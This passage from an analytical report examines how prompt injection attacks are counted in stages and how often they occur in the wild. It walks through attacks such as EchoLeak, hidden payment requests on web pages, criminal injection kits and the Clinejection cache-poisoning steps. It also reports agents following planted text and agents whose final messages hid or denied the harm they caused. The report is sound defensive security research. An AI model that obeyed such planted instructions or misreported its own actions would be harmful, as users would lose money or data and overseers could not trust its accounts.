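The five attacks that drop below four stages include Slack AI, EchoLeak and GeminiJack, a December 2025 attack that stole company data through Google's Gemini. The number of five-stage attacks falls from nine to five. The rule mostly affects how long the attacks look and hardly changes the increase from 2024 to 2025–26, which is 0.17 instead of 0.20.

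Excluding every such case would be too strict. Morris II depends on the mailbox, because the stored email has to come up in a later search before the worm can spread. The calendar attack on Gemini is a weaker case. According to its appendix entry, the invitation can take effect whenever the user asks about upcoming events, though this is not guaranteed. In the demonstration, a single request was enough. A better rule might count persistence only if the researchers showed the stored text taking effect a second time, or if a later stage depended on the storage.

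The published rule is not entirely consistent either. In IdentityMesh, instructions in a GitHub issue count as retrieval-dependent persistence, but the table records no persistence for another attack, in which a GitHub issue makes GitHub Copilot insert a backdoor into a project's code. Both issues would remain on GitHub until someone removed them. Treating them alike would either reduce IdentityMesh to four stages or raise the Copilot attack to five.

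### Does every bypass count as privilege escalation?

The labels in the table's privilege escalation column cover much more than jailbreaks. They include instruction overrides and role-play, but also delayed tool invocation, "tool confusion", "zero-click RAG" and "control bypass".

"Control bypass" is the most common label in the later part of the table, where it applies to nine of the last sixteen attacks. It covers several different things:

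- GitHub Copilot changed a setting so that it no longer had to ask before running commands.
- Reprompt had Copilot perform each action twice, because the protection was weaker the second time.
- ZombieAgent found a way to send data despite a rule against adding data to web addresses.
- Notion AI saved its edits to a document before the user had approved them, which allowed data to leave.

The first case is privilege escalation even in the traditional sense. In the Notion case, the software acted before the user approved the action. An attacker could exploit this weakness without persuading the language model to break a rule.

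Removing this label from the last sixteen attacks would lower their mean from 4.06 stages to 3.50, and the number with at least four stages from twelve to nine. This effect is larger than the one that removing retrieval-dependent persistence had on its period. The test is extreme, though, because it removes GitHub Copilot's new permission along with the doubtful cases. A fair comparison over time would have to apply the same rule to 2024, when Freysa's "tool confusion" would be open to the same objection.

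Damianakis and Psounis have compared the promptware labels with their own scheme, which classifies how attackers construct injected text. Instruction overrides and role-play match techniques in that scheme. Damianakis and Psounis place the privilege escalation labels for GeminiJack and EchoLeak, "zero-click RAG" and "auto RAG mix", outside it because they describe how the text is delivered. If both labels describe only delivery, each attack has three stages instead of four.

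Together, the two rules would reduce EchoLeak to two stages, initial access and data theft, by excluding its stored email and its "auto RAG mix". But the attack also got past a classifier, a link filter and a list of approved domains. A coder could reasonably count evading the classifier as a control bypass, which would restore the third stage. The stage would then belong in the count, but its published label would be wrong.

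The delayed action in the Gemini attack has a similar problem. The table lists delayed tool invocation as its privilege escalation, but the appendix says the escalation is that the invitation persuades Gemini to take on the role of an agent that opens links. Either could justify one stage, so the total is the same, but a second coder with only the label would not know which act to look for.

All six attacks from 2025–26 that have five stages depend on one of these two rules. The Gemini calendar attack, AgentFlayer and IdentityMesh reach five only if retrieval-dependent persistence counts as persistence. AgentHopper, ZombieAgent and Reprompt reach five only if "control bypass" counts as privilege escalation. If a coder rejected both rules, none of the six would have more than four stages. Two attacks from 2024 would still have five: ChatGPT ZombAI, which used an instruction override and ChatGPT's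 memory, and the role-play attack that explored an unknown application.

### A rule that lowers the count

The coding also makes some attacks look shorter. Brodt and colleagues leave out what ordinary malware does, so Rehberger's 2024 attack on Claude and a later one on Devin have only three stages each. Counting the malware's persistence and command and control (C2) would give each attack five.

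If only those two attacks changed, the mean would be 3.92 for 2024 and 4.05 for 2025–26. The rule suits a study of what prompts can do. But a company whose computer is under an attacker's control has less reason to care which part of the attack made that possible, so the five-stage count may be more useful to it.

### What a flexible model can measure

Brodt and colleagues anticipated such objections in January. They wrote that the boundaries between stages are not always sharp and that some techniques will not fit neatly into categories, and they offered the model as a tool for thinking rather than a rigid taxonomy. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* similarly treats the stages as optional and in no fixed order, and it allows one component of an attack to correspond to several stages.

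The model is useful even if it does not fit every attack. A security team can use it to ask where its own product might store injected text and what that text could reach. The team can do this without deciding whether a calendar invitation counts as persistence, as long as it remembers that the calendar stores invitations.

Dividing attacks into stages works less well for adding up the stages and comparing the totals between years. A count needs boundaries that stay the same from one attack to the next, even if they are somewhat arbitrary. The reported mean rose by 0.20 of a stage between 2024 and 2025–26, but the 2025–26 mean shifts by 0.29 depending on whether stored emails and similar items count as persistence.

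## What a sample of thirty-six can show

Even if every coding dispute were settled, the reported rise would depend on a small number of attacks. By Brodt and colleagues' published codes, none of the three attacks from 2023 had at least four stages, compared with seven of the twelve from 2024 (58%) and fifteen of the twenty-one from 2025–26 (71%). Percentages from such small groups can differ a good deal by chance.

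### Could the rise be chance?

Fisher's exact test is a common way to compare small groups. It gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the period had no effect on how long attacks were. This probability is the p-value, and statisticians conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

The comparison between 2023 and all later attacks is simple enough to do by hand. Imagine the thirty-six attacks as cards, twenty-two marked long and fourteen marked short. Someone shuffles them and deals three to stand for 2023. The chance that all three are short is

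$$\frac{14}{36} \times \frac{13}{35} \times \frac{12}{34} \approx 0.051$$

which is just above the conventional limit. This is a one-sided test, because it counts only results in the expected direction. Counting equally unlikely results in the other direction would not change the figure, since three long cards would turn up 22% of the time.

The comparison between 2024 and 2025–26 leaves out the three cards from 2023. Of the remaining thirty-three, twenty-two are long, and the dealer now deals twelve to stand for 2024. On average, such a deal contains eight long attacks. The real number was seven. The probability of exactly $k$ long attacks is

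$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{22}{k}\binom{11}{12-k}}{\binom{33}{12}}$$

where $\binom{22}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the twenty-two long attacks, and the other brackets work the same way.

| Long attacks among the twelve | Probability |
|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 12.5% |
| 7 (the real number) | 22.2% |
| 8 | 29.7% |
| 9 | 23.1% |
| 10 or more | 12.4% |

The two-sided p-value adds up the probabilities of all outcomes that are no more likely than the observed one. Only eight and nine are more likely, and the probabilities of the rest add up to about 0.47. If nothing had changed after 2024, a random sample would show a difference this large almost half the time. The difference is even smaller for attacks with five stages, which were three of twelve in 2024 and six of twenty-one in 2025–26.

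A high p-value doesn't show that attacks stopped getting longer. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of long attacks runs from a fall of 21 percentage points to a rise of 47, so the data are compatible with a large fall, no change or a large rise. By the usual formula, a study would need about 200 attacks from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in that share from 58% to 71%.

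### How much one attack weighs

The result for 2023 is closer to significance, but it depends on three cases. Changing one of them or adding another shifts the p-value considerably.

| Change to the 2023 attacks | Long attacks in 2023 | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | 0.051 |
| Code the paper by Greshake and colleagues as long | 1 of 3 | 0.29 |
| Add the theft of email through ChatGPT plugins, coded as long | 1 of 4 | 0.14 |
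| Add the car dealership's chatbot, coded as short | 0 of 4 | 0.021 |

The first change has the largest effect. Brodt and colleagues count three stages in the paper by Greshake and colleagues, who also tested stored instructions, instructions fetched remotely, and an attack that spread by email. Counting those as persistence, command and control (C2), and lateral movement would give the paper six stages, more than any other entry in the collection. The mean for 2023 would rise from 2.67 to 3.67, close to the 2024 mean of 3.75, and most of the reported growth would disappear.

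A count of six stages has some precedent, since Brodt and colleagues combined two attacks in their entry for ZombieAgent and accepted a laboratory test for Morris II. But the three behaviours came from separate tests with mock-up tools, and nobody carried out the full six-stage attack, so three stages is the better code for what Greshake and colleagues did to Bing Chat. A separate entry for the test application, with perhaps four stages, would be easier to defend.

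The last two rows involve attacks the collection could have included. The plugin attack reaches four stages if the step from one plugin to another counts as lateral movement. The dealership's chatbot had no stored text and nowhere for an attack to spread. Adding only the chatbot attack would make the rise significant, whereas adding only the plugin attack would make it look like chance.

### Twelve entries from one researcher

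Fisher's test also assumes that the attacks are independent of one another. According to the reference list, twelve of the thirty-six come from Johann Rehberger. Nassi co-wrote three more, and the security company PromptArmor published another three. Three other companies, Trail of Bits, Aim Security and Noma Security, published two each. These six sources account for twenty-four entries, and the remaining twelve each come from a different source.

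Some of these entries build on others. AgentHopper, Rehberger's virus for coding agents, uses GitHub Copilot's ability to change its own settings, which the table lists separately. His attack on Windsurf, another coding tool, repeats the idea of SpAIware, his 2024 attack on ChatGPT's memory. An idea that works on one product often works on another, so the second entry adds less information than a new attack by someone else would.

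But Rehberger's attacks alone do not explain the rise. His entries average 3.00 stages in 2023, 3.80 in 2024 and 4.00 in 2025–26, while everyone else's average 2.50, 3.71 and 3.93.

The dates matter more. Eight of the twenty-one attacks from 2025–26 are dated August 2025 in the table, the month of the Black Hat USA conference and Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs. Four of the eight are his. These eight attacks average 4.25 stages and the other thirteen average 3.77, almost the same as the 2024 average of 3.75, so nearly all of the small rise after 2024 comes from August 2025.

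The reference list dates two of the eight differently from the table, putting one of the attacks on the coding agent Devin in April and IdentityMesh in July. Moving them out of August leaves the average for the rest of the period at 3.80. Singling out a month after seeing the results is not a fair statistical test, but it shows how much the timing of publication can affect a collection this small.

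### Demonstrations, a contest and hostile use

None of the thirty-six entries is a clear case of hostile use, meaning an attack on people who had not agreed to it. Thirty-four are attacks that researchers, security companies or enthusiasts tested and published. The other two are a test by *The Guardian*, which used hidden text on a web page to change ChatGPT's search answers, and the Freysa contest.

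*The Guardian*'s test is the least certain of these. In their reference list, Brodt and colleagues write that hidden text led to a documented theft of cryptocurrency, but their main table records only manipulated output. They also cite a case that is not in the table, in which a trading agent called AIXBT lost about $100,000 in cryptocurrency in March 2025. According to the title of one news report they cite, the thief had gained access to the agent's dashboard. If so, a stolen login may have had more to do with the theft than text planted in the agent's data.

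*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a much larger catalogue, shows how far demonstrations can differ from recorded harm. It sorts 199 incidents, made public between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an agent's own action caused harm or served an attacker.

| Kind of incident | Number | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks demonstrated by researchers on released products | 89 | 76 |
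| Harm outside tests | 72 | 2 |

Of the other 38 incidents, 28 came from AI companies' own evaluations and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports. Of the 72 cases of harm outside tests, 62 involved no attacker. In a typical case, an agent deleted the wrong database while trying to do its job.

Language models assigned these labels. One of the researchers checked a random sample of thirty and agreed with every label. A model then relabelled the 72 cases of harm without seeing the first labels, and its labels for whether an attacker was present matched the originals in 66 of them.

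The count of two prompt injections is still a poor estimate of how often such attacks succeed, because a company may never notice that someone copied a document, especially if the assistant's answer looked normal. Loss of data, the most common harm among the 72 cases, is easier to notice, as when a database disappears. Wang and colleagues warn that their catalogue probably over-represents the incidents people choose to write about.

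Published demonstrations therefore give a lower limit on what is possible. Morris II shows that someone could build a five-stage attack by March 2024, and a six-stage attack may have been possible too, even though the collection contains none. The collection cannot show how often attacks happen, because nobody knows how many attempts are missing from it. It also provides little evidence about the skill of an ordinary attacker. Rehberger is a specialist who kept adjusting his text until ChatGPT followed it, and a thief might give up sooner or buy a method from somebody like him.

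### What gets published

The first researcher to steal data through an image address had more to report than someone who later did the same to a similar product, unless the later attack added something new, such as instructions that survive in memory. Cato Networks calls HashJack the first known attack of its kind in the title of its post, and Brodt and colleagues organise much of their account of 2024 around firsts, including the first C2 channel and the first reconnaissance. An extra stage is one way for an attack to be new, so published attacks could become longer even if the attacks people suffer did not. New attacks are not always longer, though. HashJack has only two stages, and its novelty lies in where the text was hidden.

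Unreported attacks could shift the average number of stages in either direction. Criminals have good reason not to describe a method that still works, and a company may fix a flaw without announcing it. A thief who wants one password gains nothing by adding stages, which suggests that many hidden attacks are short. But spyware that stays in an assistant's memory would count as having many stages and would be hard to discover.

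The shift from chatbots to products with more powers also affects the averages. Comparing attacks within a category removes part of this effect but leaves very few cases to compare.

| Category in the study | 2023 | 2024 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers, search and chatbots | 3.00 (2 attacks) | 3.50 (4) | 3.50 (2) |
| Workplace assistants | none | 4.00 (2) | 4.17 (6) |
| Coding assistants | none | none | 3.86 (7) |

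Attacks on browsers and chatbots did not get longer after 2024, and attacks on workplace assistants hardly did. Even within these categories, the products changed. ChatGPT, for example, had no memory in 2023 but had one by late 2024. Separating attackers' progress from the growth of the products would require running old and new attacks against the same versions of the same applications.

### A larger collection

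A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but can have the same bias. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed attacks on AI agents published up to July 2026. They publish their search terms, which led to 186 candidate sources. They kept 98 of these and extracted 284 attacks, nearly eight times as many as in the promptware study.

Truong-Le and colleagues sorted the attacks by mechanism and did not compare stage counts between years, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the reported rise. Attacks through tools, including false tool descriptions, form the largest group, with 70 attacks from 21 papers. Prompt injection and the hijacking of an agent's actions account for 57 attacks from 38 papers, so which group looks more common depends on whether one counts attacks or papers. They say that their frequencies reflect the literature, not how common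 the attacks are in practice. They also caution against treating several attacks from the same source as independent observations.

The review shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as one attack. Two coders, working separately, listed 280 and 251 attacks. The lists contained 367 different attacks in total, and only 164 appeared in both. When both coders had listed an attack and assigned it a class, they chose the same class 79% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about which attacks to list, which the 79% figure does not measure. A further round of checking against the sources settled the disagreements.

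The review also excludes attacks that only produce an unwanted answer. This rule would probably remove three of the thirty-six promptware attacks: the hidden text in an image for GPT-4V, *The Guardian*'s test, and ArtPrompt, which disguises forbidden words as pictures made of typed characters. The averages would then be 3.00 stages in 2023, 4.00 in 2024 and 3.95 in 2025–26. The average would still rise from 2023 to 2024, but it would then fall slightly instead of rising again. The rule is reasonable for a study of agents, and Brodt and colleagues had equally good reason to include simple attacks in a history of prompt injection.

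### Which records would show the stages

Counting the stages in hostile attacks would require evidence of what happened inside each application, which public reports seldom provide. Wang and colleagues started with 253 incident records and corrected 76 after checking more detailed sources. They then rebuilt 96 incidents offline to see whether current models would make the same mistakes. They found that reports rarely include the model's version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool output that came just before the harm.

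Such omissions can determine whether an attack works. Of the 108 reconstructions, 51 did not reproduce the harm at first, and 11 of those lacked a product detail that the report had left out. In four attacks, the missing detail was that the application displays images in its answers. Adding the missing details made eight of the eleven work, but EchoLeak still did not reproduce.

An agent's own account of what happened can't replace records. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm.

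*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reconstruct an attack from an agent's logs. The method needs the user's requests, the agent's written reasoning, and every tool call with its result. An investigator starts from a suspicious action, such as deleting a file. The software compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for, then traces the unauthorised ones to the outside text that prompted them.

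In one example, a user asks an agent to download a program from a website and upload it to GitHub. Instructions on the website make the agent add the attacker's access key to the GitHub account and later erase its own working memory. The legitimate upload continues between these steps. If someone notices only the erased memory, reconstructing the attack's steps leads them back to the access key, which the owner can then revoke.

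The researchers mixed 600 successful attacks from two benchmarks with five months of ordinary logs, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. The software found the exact log line where the malicious text entered in 94% of cases, and recovered about 90% of the malicious tool calls. Because these were benchmark attacks with complete logs, the figures may not carry over to an investigation where half the records are missing.

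The design would also miss some of the attacks in the promptware collection. It covers only attacks that lead to a tool call, which excludes thefts like EchoLeak, where the data left through an image in the answer. It also searches only the part of the log between the suspicious action and the user request just before it. In the calendar attack on Gemini, that request was the word "thanks", and the invitation had entered the context window earlier, so the search would miss it, as it would miss a memory planted a month before.

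Investigating some attacks also requires more detailed records than a log of the agent's activity. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a research assistant that produced a false report about a company's share price. Its log contained the research plan and the web pages it had opened. These records ruled out a manipulated page or something the model had made up, leaving the application's own document store as the likely source. But the log did not show which function in the program had loaded the poisoned document, and the source code contained 1,518 candidates. If the program had logged that function's inputs, the investigator could have identified the file to delete.

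Their tool, Origin, narrows the candidates by linking parts of the source code to the agent's activities. In eight test incidents across five applications, an analyst using it found the right function every time. It covers applications in which ordinary code determines the order of the steps, but not agents in which the language model does. Cai and colleagues also point out that developers often keep few detailed logs because of cost or privacy, or because nobody foresaw which calls would matter.

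Taken together with the definitions of the seven promptware stages, this research suggests that an investigator would need roughly the following records.

| Stage | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The outside text, its source and the moment the application loaded it |
| Privilege escalation | The system prompt, earlier refusals and any changes to permissions |
| Reconnaissance | The agent's reasoning and its searches for tools or data |
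| Persistence | Every change to memory or stored documents, linked across conversations |
| Command and control | Each page the application fetched, as it read at that moment |
| Lateral movement | Logs from the second application or user as well as the first |
| Action on objective | Tool calls and results, and the addresses of any images the answer loaded |

No single organisation is likely to hold all of these. For example, when an email assistant infects someone at another company, the evidence of lateral movement is in that company's logs. The text on a page used as a C2 channel is even harder to recover, because the attacker can edit or delete the page as soon as the assistant has read it.

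## 2025–2026: prompt injections by real attackers

When security companies don't have an application's logs, they mostly search for the text that attackers plant. Since late 2025 they have found a good deal of it on public websites. Hidden instructions on a page show what its author wanted an AI application to do, but not whether any application read or obeyed them. Much more is known about the compromise of the coding tool Cline in early 2026, in which an injected prompt very probably led to a tampered release that users downloaded about 4,000 times.

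### Google's scan of the web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injected prompts in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. The researchers first searched for phrases known from prompt injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

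| Category | What Google found |
|---|---|
| Pranks | Hidden text telling AI assistants to change their tone |
| Guidance | Requests to add context when summarising the page |
| Promotion | Instructions to recommend one business over others |
| Deterrence | Requests to stay away, or a link to an endless page that wastes an agent's resources |
| Data theft | A small number of simple attempts, at least one of them a website author's experiment |
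| Destruction | Commands to delete all the files on the user's computer |

Google saw no significant number of advanced attacks, such as copies of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. It concluded that attackers had not yet used that research on a large scale. Even the destructive commands seemed to come mostly from individuals who were experimenting or joking, and Google thought the example it published was unlikely to work.

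This is some of the best evidence that hostile use lagged behind the demonstrations, but the scan could not have found most of the longer attacks. Common Crawl contains mainly static pages and leaves out most social media. It also excludes private mailboxes and calendars, where EchoLeak and the calendar attack on Gemini began. Searching for familiar phrases also misses attackers careful enough to avoid them, as EchoLeak's did.

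Google also repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and reports a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It does not publish the number of malicious pages in either month, so readers cannot tell whether the rise could easily be due to chance. A 32% rise could mean an increase from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If nothing had changed and each page were an independent event, the smaller counts would differ by that much roughly a third of the time, and the larger counts almost never would.

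The size of the archive also affects the count. An edition with 3 billion pages would contain about 50% more injections than one with 2 billion, even if they were equally common in both. Google does not say whether it adjusted for this, or whether it counted pages or websites. If it counted pages, one person who added a hidden line to every page of a large site could account for much of the increase. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* calls the rise a sharp uptick, but the published figure can't establish that.

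### Hidden requests for money

A month before Google, the security company Palo Alto Networks had presented a more alarming picture in *Fooling AI Agents*, by its research team, Unit 42. The paper describes a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The scammer apparently expected an AI system to review the advertisement, and hid 24 attempts in the page to convince it that a compliance team had already approved the ad. Some were in transparent or zero-size text, while others were encoded or repeated in several languages.

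In the promptware model, the 24 attempts count as three stages: reaching the reviewer, overriding its instructions and obtaining approval. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such a page deceiving a live advertising system.

The other twelve cases range from theft to pointless instructions. One page had instructions for agents to buy running shoes, another to sign the user up for a paid subscription, and a third to print the word "cabbage" five million times. A personal website described its owner to AI recruiters as "extremely qualified", similar to the doctored CV in David C's example.

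Unit 42 rated the severity of these cases by the attacker's intent, because it had little information about which techniques worked. A hidden instruction telling an AI agent to delete its database is therefore rated "critical", even if no agent with a database ever opened the page. Across all the team's detections, the most common intent was to produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%. Destroying data accounted for 14.2% and bypassing content moderation for 9.5%. Like Google, Unit 42 did not publish the total behind its figures.

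Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published in the same week as Google's post, describes ten pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for similar phrases. Two contained instructions to send money. In one, a comment in the page's code gave a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and the buttons to press. In the other, the page's metadata directed agents to a donation link on the payment service Stripe and included the word "ultrathink", apparently to make the request more persuasive.

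The PayPal instruction could work only on an agent that had payment details and did not ask its user before paying, and the text gave the agent no reason to send $5,000. Sewani considers the instruction ready for immediate use in an attack because it is so specific, but naming an amount takes no effort. The PayPal account was called "shiftypumpkin", so the instruction may have been a joke.

Several of the other pages also look more like jokes or protests than crime. One told AI assistants to write a poem about corn, another made them insert the word "cows", and a third labeled its instruction "AI funnies". A fourth told the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in security puzzles. Sewani treats all ten authors as attackers, and by that standard the number of attacks depends heavily on how many people write such instructions as jokes.

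He also infers that several attackers were using a shared template or toolkit. His evidence is a hidden paragraph from a single website, and the post does not identify other sites with the same text. Website owners may instead have copied a line they had seen elsewhere. The evidence is slightly better in the donation case, since Unit 42 had found a similar Stripe request in the metadata of a different site. The two sites could share a template or simply belong to the same person. According to Help Net Security, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

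The companies' findings overlap, so adding them together would count some sites twice. The page with the $5,000 request is on both Unit 42's list and Forcepoint's. The site selling running shoes appeared again in July as part of a larger scheme.

### A licence fee for AI agents

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a scheme better designed than a bare request for money. Its main example is a website with documentation for a Python software library that does not exist. The site's owner filled the page with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help might find it. The owner also hid text on the page claiming that the agent could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence, and repeated the claim in the structured data that websites provide for search engines. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether to a wallet. After an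 ether payment, the site displayed a fake key.

A small licence fee is a plausible expense in a programming task, so the agent might pay it without recognising the request as a change of plan. Zscaler found a connection between the page and ten GitHub repositories, each of which led to a similar site on a different subject. One of these sites was the running-shoe site from Unit 42's list, so the scheme had probably begun by March.

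Zscaler tested the page with an agent it built that could browse the web and make payments. The agent had no spending limit, and no real money was used. Zscaler tried it with 26 language models, and four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test conditions favored the attacker, since a cautious company would at least limit spending. But Zscaler does not report how many times it ran each model, and a model that refused once might have paid on another attempt.

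A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text instructed language models to ignore previous directions and rank the site as the official source. The same 26 models judged whether the site was genuine. None accepted the fake when the real DeBank site was available for comparison. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the other sources did not include the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. A wrong answer could send a user to the fake site, though it would not lose anyone money by itself.

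Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact". The pages were real, but the payments took place in a sandbox. The cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and the researchers suspected it came from earlier scams. Even a payment of the right size would not show that an AI agent had sent it, because the site showed the same payment options to human visitors.

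OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) records that agents made unauthorised payments and that users lost money, although Zscaler's post documents no victim. The OECD summary is AI-generated, like the database's entry on ZombieAgent. Anyone using such a database to count successful attacks would include this one.

### Injection tools for sale

Meanwhile, criminals were advertising software that writes injections for other people. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes tools advertised on closed criminal forums that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. News coverage that continued into August, including Underhill (2026), *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, drew on Proofpoint's research and is not independent evidence.

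The tools use methods that researchers had already demonstrated. The email generator hides white text on a white background. The calendar generator hides instructions in the meeting agenda to upload data to a location the attacker controls. The victim's calendar may add the invitation automatically, and the victim's assistant reads the instructions if it later summarises the meeting. Nassi and colleagues had published their calendar attack on Gemini less than a year earlier, although Proofpoint does not trace the tool to their work.

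Some of the products may not do what buyers expect. In one sample PDF, the instruction to send out all the user's spreadsheets was in a part of the file that an AI agent might never process. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use hidden injections regularly or on a large scale. It suspected criminals had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still worked so well.

The calendar tool also includes an instruction to delete the injected prompt after the data has been stolen. Deleting the prompt sacrifices persistence but leaves less evidence, which may suit an attacker who already has the files.

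The attacks in these texts involve few of the promptware stages. The counts below include every stage the writer attempted, but text counts as escalation only if it was meant to override an instruction or restriction.

| Text | Intended stages | Count | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam advertisement | Initial access, privilege escalation, action | 3 | No confirmed approval |
| $5,000 PayPal request | Initial access, action | 2 | No known payment |
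| False licence fee | Initial access, action | 2 | Four of 26 models paid in a sandbox |
| Fake DeBank site | Initial access, privilege escalation, action | 3 | Two of 26 models accepted it in tests |
| Calendar invitation from a criminal tool | Initial access, persistence, action | 3 | On sale, but no regular use seen |

The invitation counts as persistent only under Brodt and colleagues' broad rule that being stored in a calendar is enough. For each of the five texts, it is uncertain whether the attack achieved even initial access outside a test.

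### How an issue title led to a tampered release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in a code editor or from the command line. Its developers manage the project on GitHub, and on 21 December 2025 they added an automated job that used Anthropic's Claude to sort and answer new issues. According to The Hacker News (2026), they did this to reduce the maintainers' work.

The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that this job had two dangerous settings. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and Claude could run any command on the machine where the job took place. The job also copied the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how an attacker could get from there to Cline's official releases:

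1. The attacker opens an issue with a title that looks like an error message and tells Claude to install a helper program.
2. Claude runs the installation command, which automatically starts a script written by the attacker.
3. The script fills the project's cache, a store of files that GitHub's automated jobs reuse, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub deletes older files to make room, and the script puts altered versions in their place.
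4. During the night, a different job loads the altered files while preparing a test version of Cline. This job has access to the publishing tokens, which work like passwords for releasing new versions.
5. The attacker's code steals the tokens. They also work for official releases, because the test and official versions have the same publisher or package.

Only the first two steps involve prompt injection. The rest are ordinary intrusion, for which Khan had already released a research tool. The installation started the script before Claude could read it, and Claude did not choose the later targets. When Khan tested the injection on a copy of Cline's repository, Claude ran the command every time.

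He reported the problem to Cline privately on 1 January 2026 and tried again by email and direct message, but got no reply that addressed it. His test repository was public, and somebody appears to have found it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used archived GitHub activity and an AI investigation tool to work out what happened next. On 28 January, an account called "glthub-actions", with an L in place of the first I, opened an issue on the real Cline project with a title that closely followed Khan's tests. Five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

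Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way typical of Khan's cache tool. Khan noticed the failures and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable job about half an hour later.

The attacker probably had the tokens by then. On 10 February an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working credentials for Cline, and Khan passed the warning on. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing tokens and that the old ones no longer worked. But it had deleted the wrong token, and on 17 February someone used the remaining one to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool on npm, a public library of software packages.

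Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) places the exploitation eight days after Khan's disclosure, on the date of the tampered release. Bargury's evidence indicates that the prompt injection took place twelve days before the disclosure. The order matters for judging the response, because removing the job on 9 February blocked further attacks by that route but had no effect on a token that had already been stolen.

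### What the release did

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in that it also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later, withdrew the bad one and revoked the correct token.

StepSecurity, a software security company, counted about 4,000 downloads in that period, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a headline that counts each download as a separate machine. The number of people affected could be lower, because one programmer may download a package several times and automated systems download packages too. Some of the installations did succeed, since Microsoft observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

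The incident could have been much larger. Khan warned that stolen tokens would also let an attacker update Cline's code editor extensions, which had about five million installs. According to Plushcap's summary of the company's account, the extensions were not affected.

People also disagree about how harmful the release was. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) states that "no malicious code was delivered", because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, classifies the package as malicious. OpenClaw may have been harmless, but thousands of downloads came with an AI agent that nobody had asked for and that could have broad access to a programmer's computer.

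The motive is also unclear. Bargury thinks the person behind "glthub-actions" was a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws for recognition or money. The release did little damage, and the person used a service popular with security testers and had probed a repository a day earlier that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. But neither Cline nor the people who downloaded the package had invited such testing, so this was hostile use, unlike the Freysa contest.

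The evidence also has gaps. Khan calls the issue-sorting job the most obvious way in, but does not claim to have proved that the attacker used it. Bargury recovered the issue's title but not the attacker's script, which its owner had deleted. The link between the account that opened the issue in January and the person who published the release in February is also an inference, though the tests, the failed jobs and the stolen token strongly support it.

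### Counting the stages in the Cline attack

The result depends on whether the count stops where the prompt injection stops.

| Stage | Prompt injection only | Whole intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 1: the title enters Claude's context window | 1 |
| Privilege escalation | 0 or 1: the title diverts Claude from its task, but Claude already had permission to run commands | 1: the attacker obtains publishing tokens |
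| Reconnaissance | 0: the attacker had Khan's tests to copy | 0 |
| Persistence | 0: the title had to work only once | 1: altered files wait in the cache |
| Command and control | 0 | 0: no evidence of a channel for new commands |
| Lateral movement | 0 | 1: from the issue job to the release job |
| Action on objective | 1: Claude runs the attacker's code | 1: the attacker publishes the release |
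| **Stage count** | **2 or 3** | **5** |

This attack would probably have three stages under Brodt and colleagues' rule on ordinary malware. That is fewer than the average of 3.95 for the demonstrations from 2025–26, even though the attack reached actual users and most of those demonstrations did not. The attacker did not need a prompt that could persist or spread, because existing tools could do both more reliably once Claude had run the script.

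Khan's advice to Cline was also mostly ordinary security practice. He recommended that jobs with access to publishing tokens not load shared files, and that test versions have separate tokens that can't be used for official releases. Claude only needed to read issues and reply to them, so he advised Cline to remove its ability to run arbitrary commands or edit files.

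## 2025–2026: experiments on how far an injection gets

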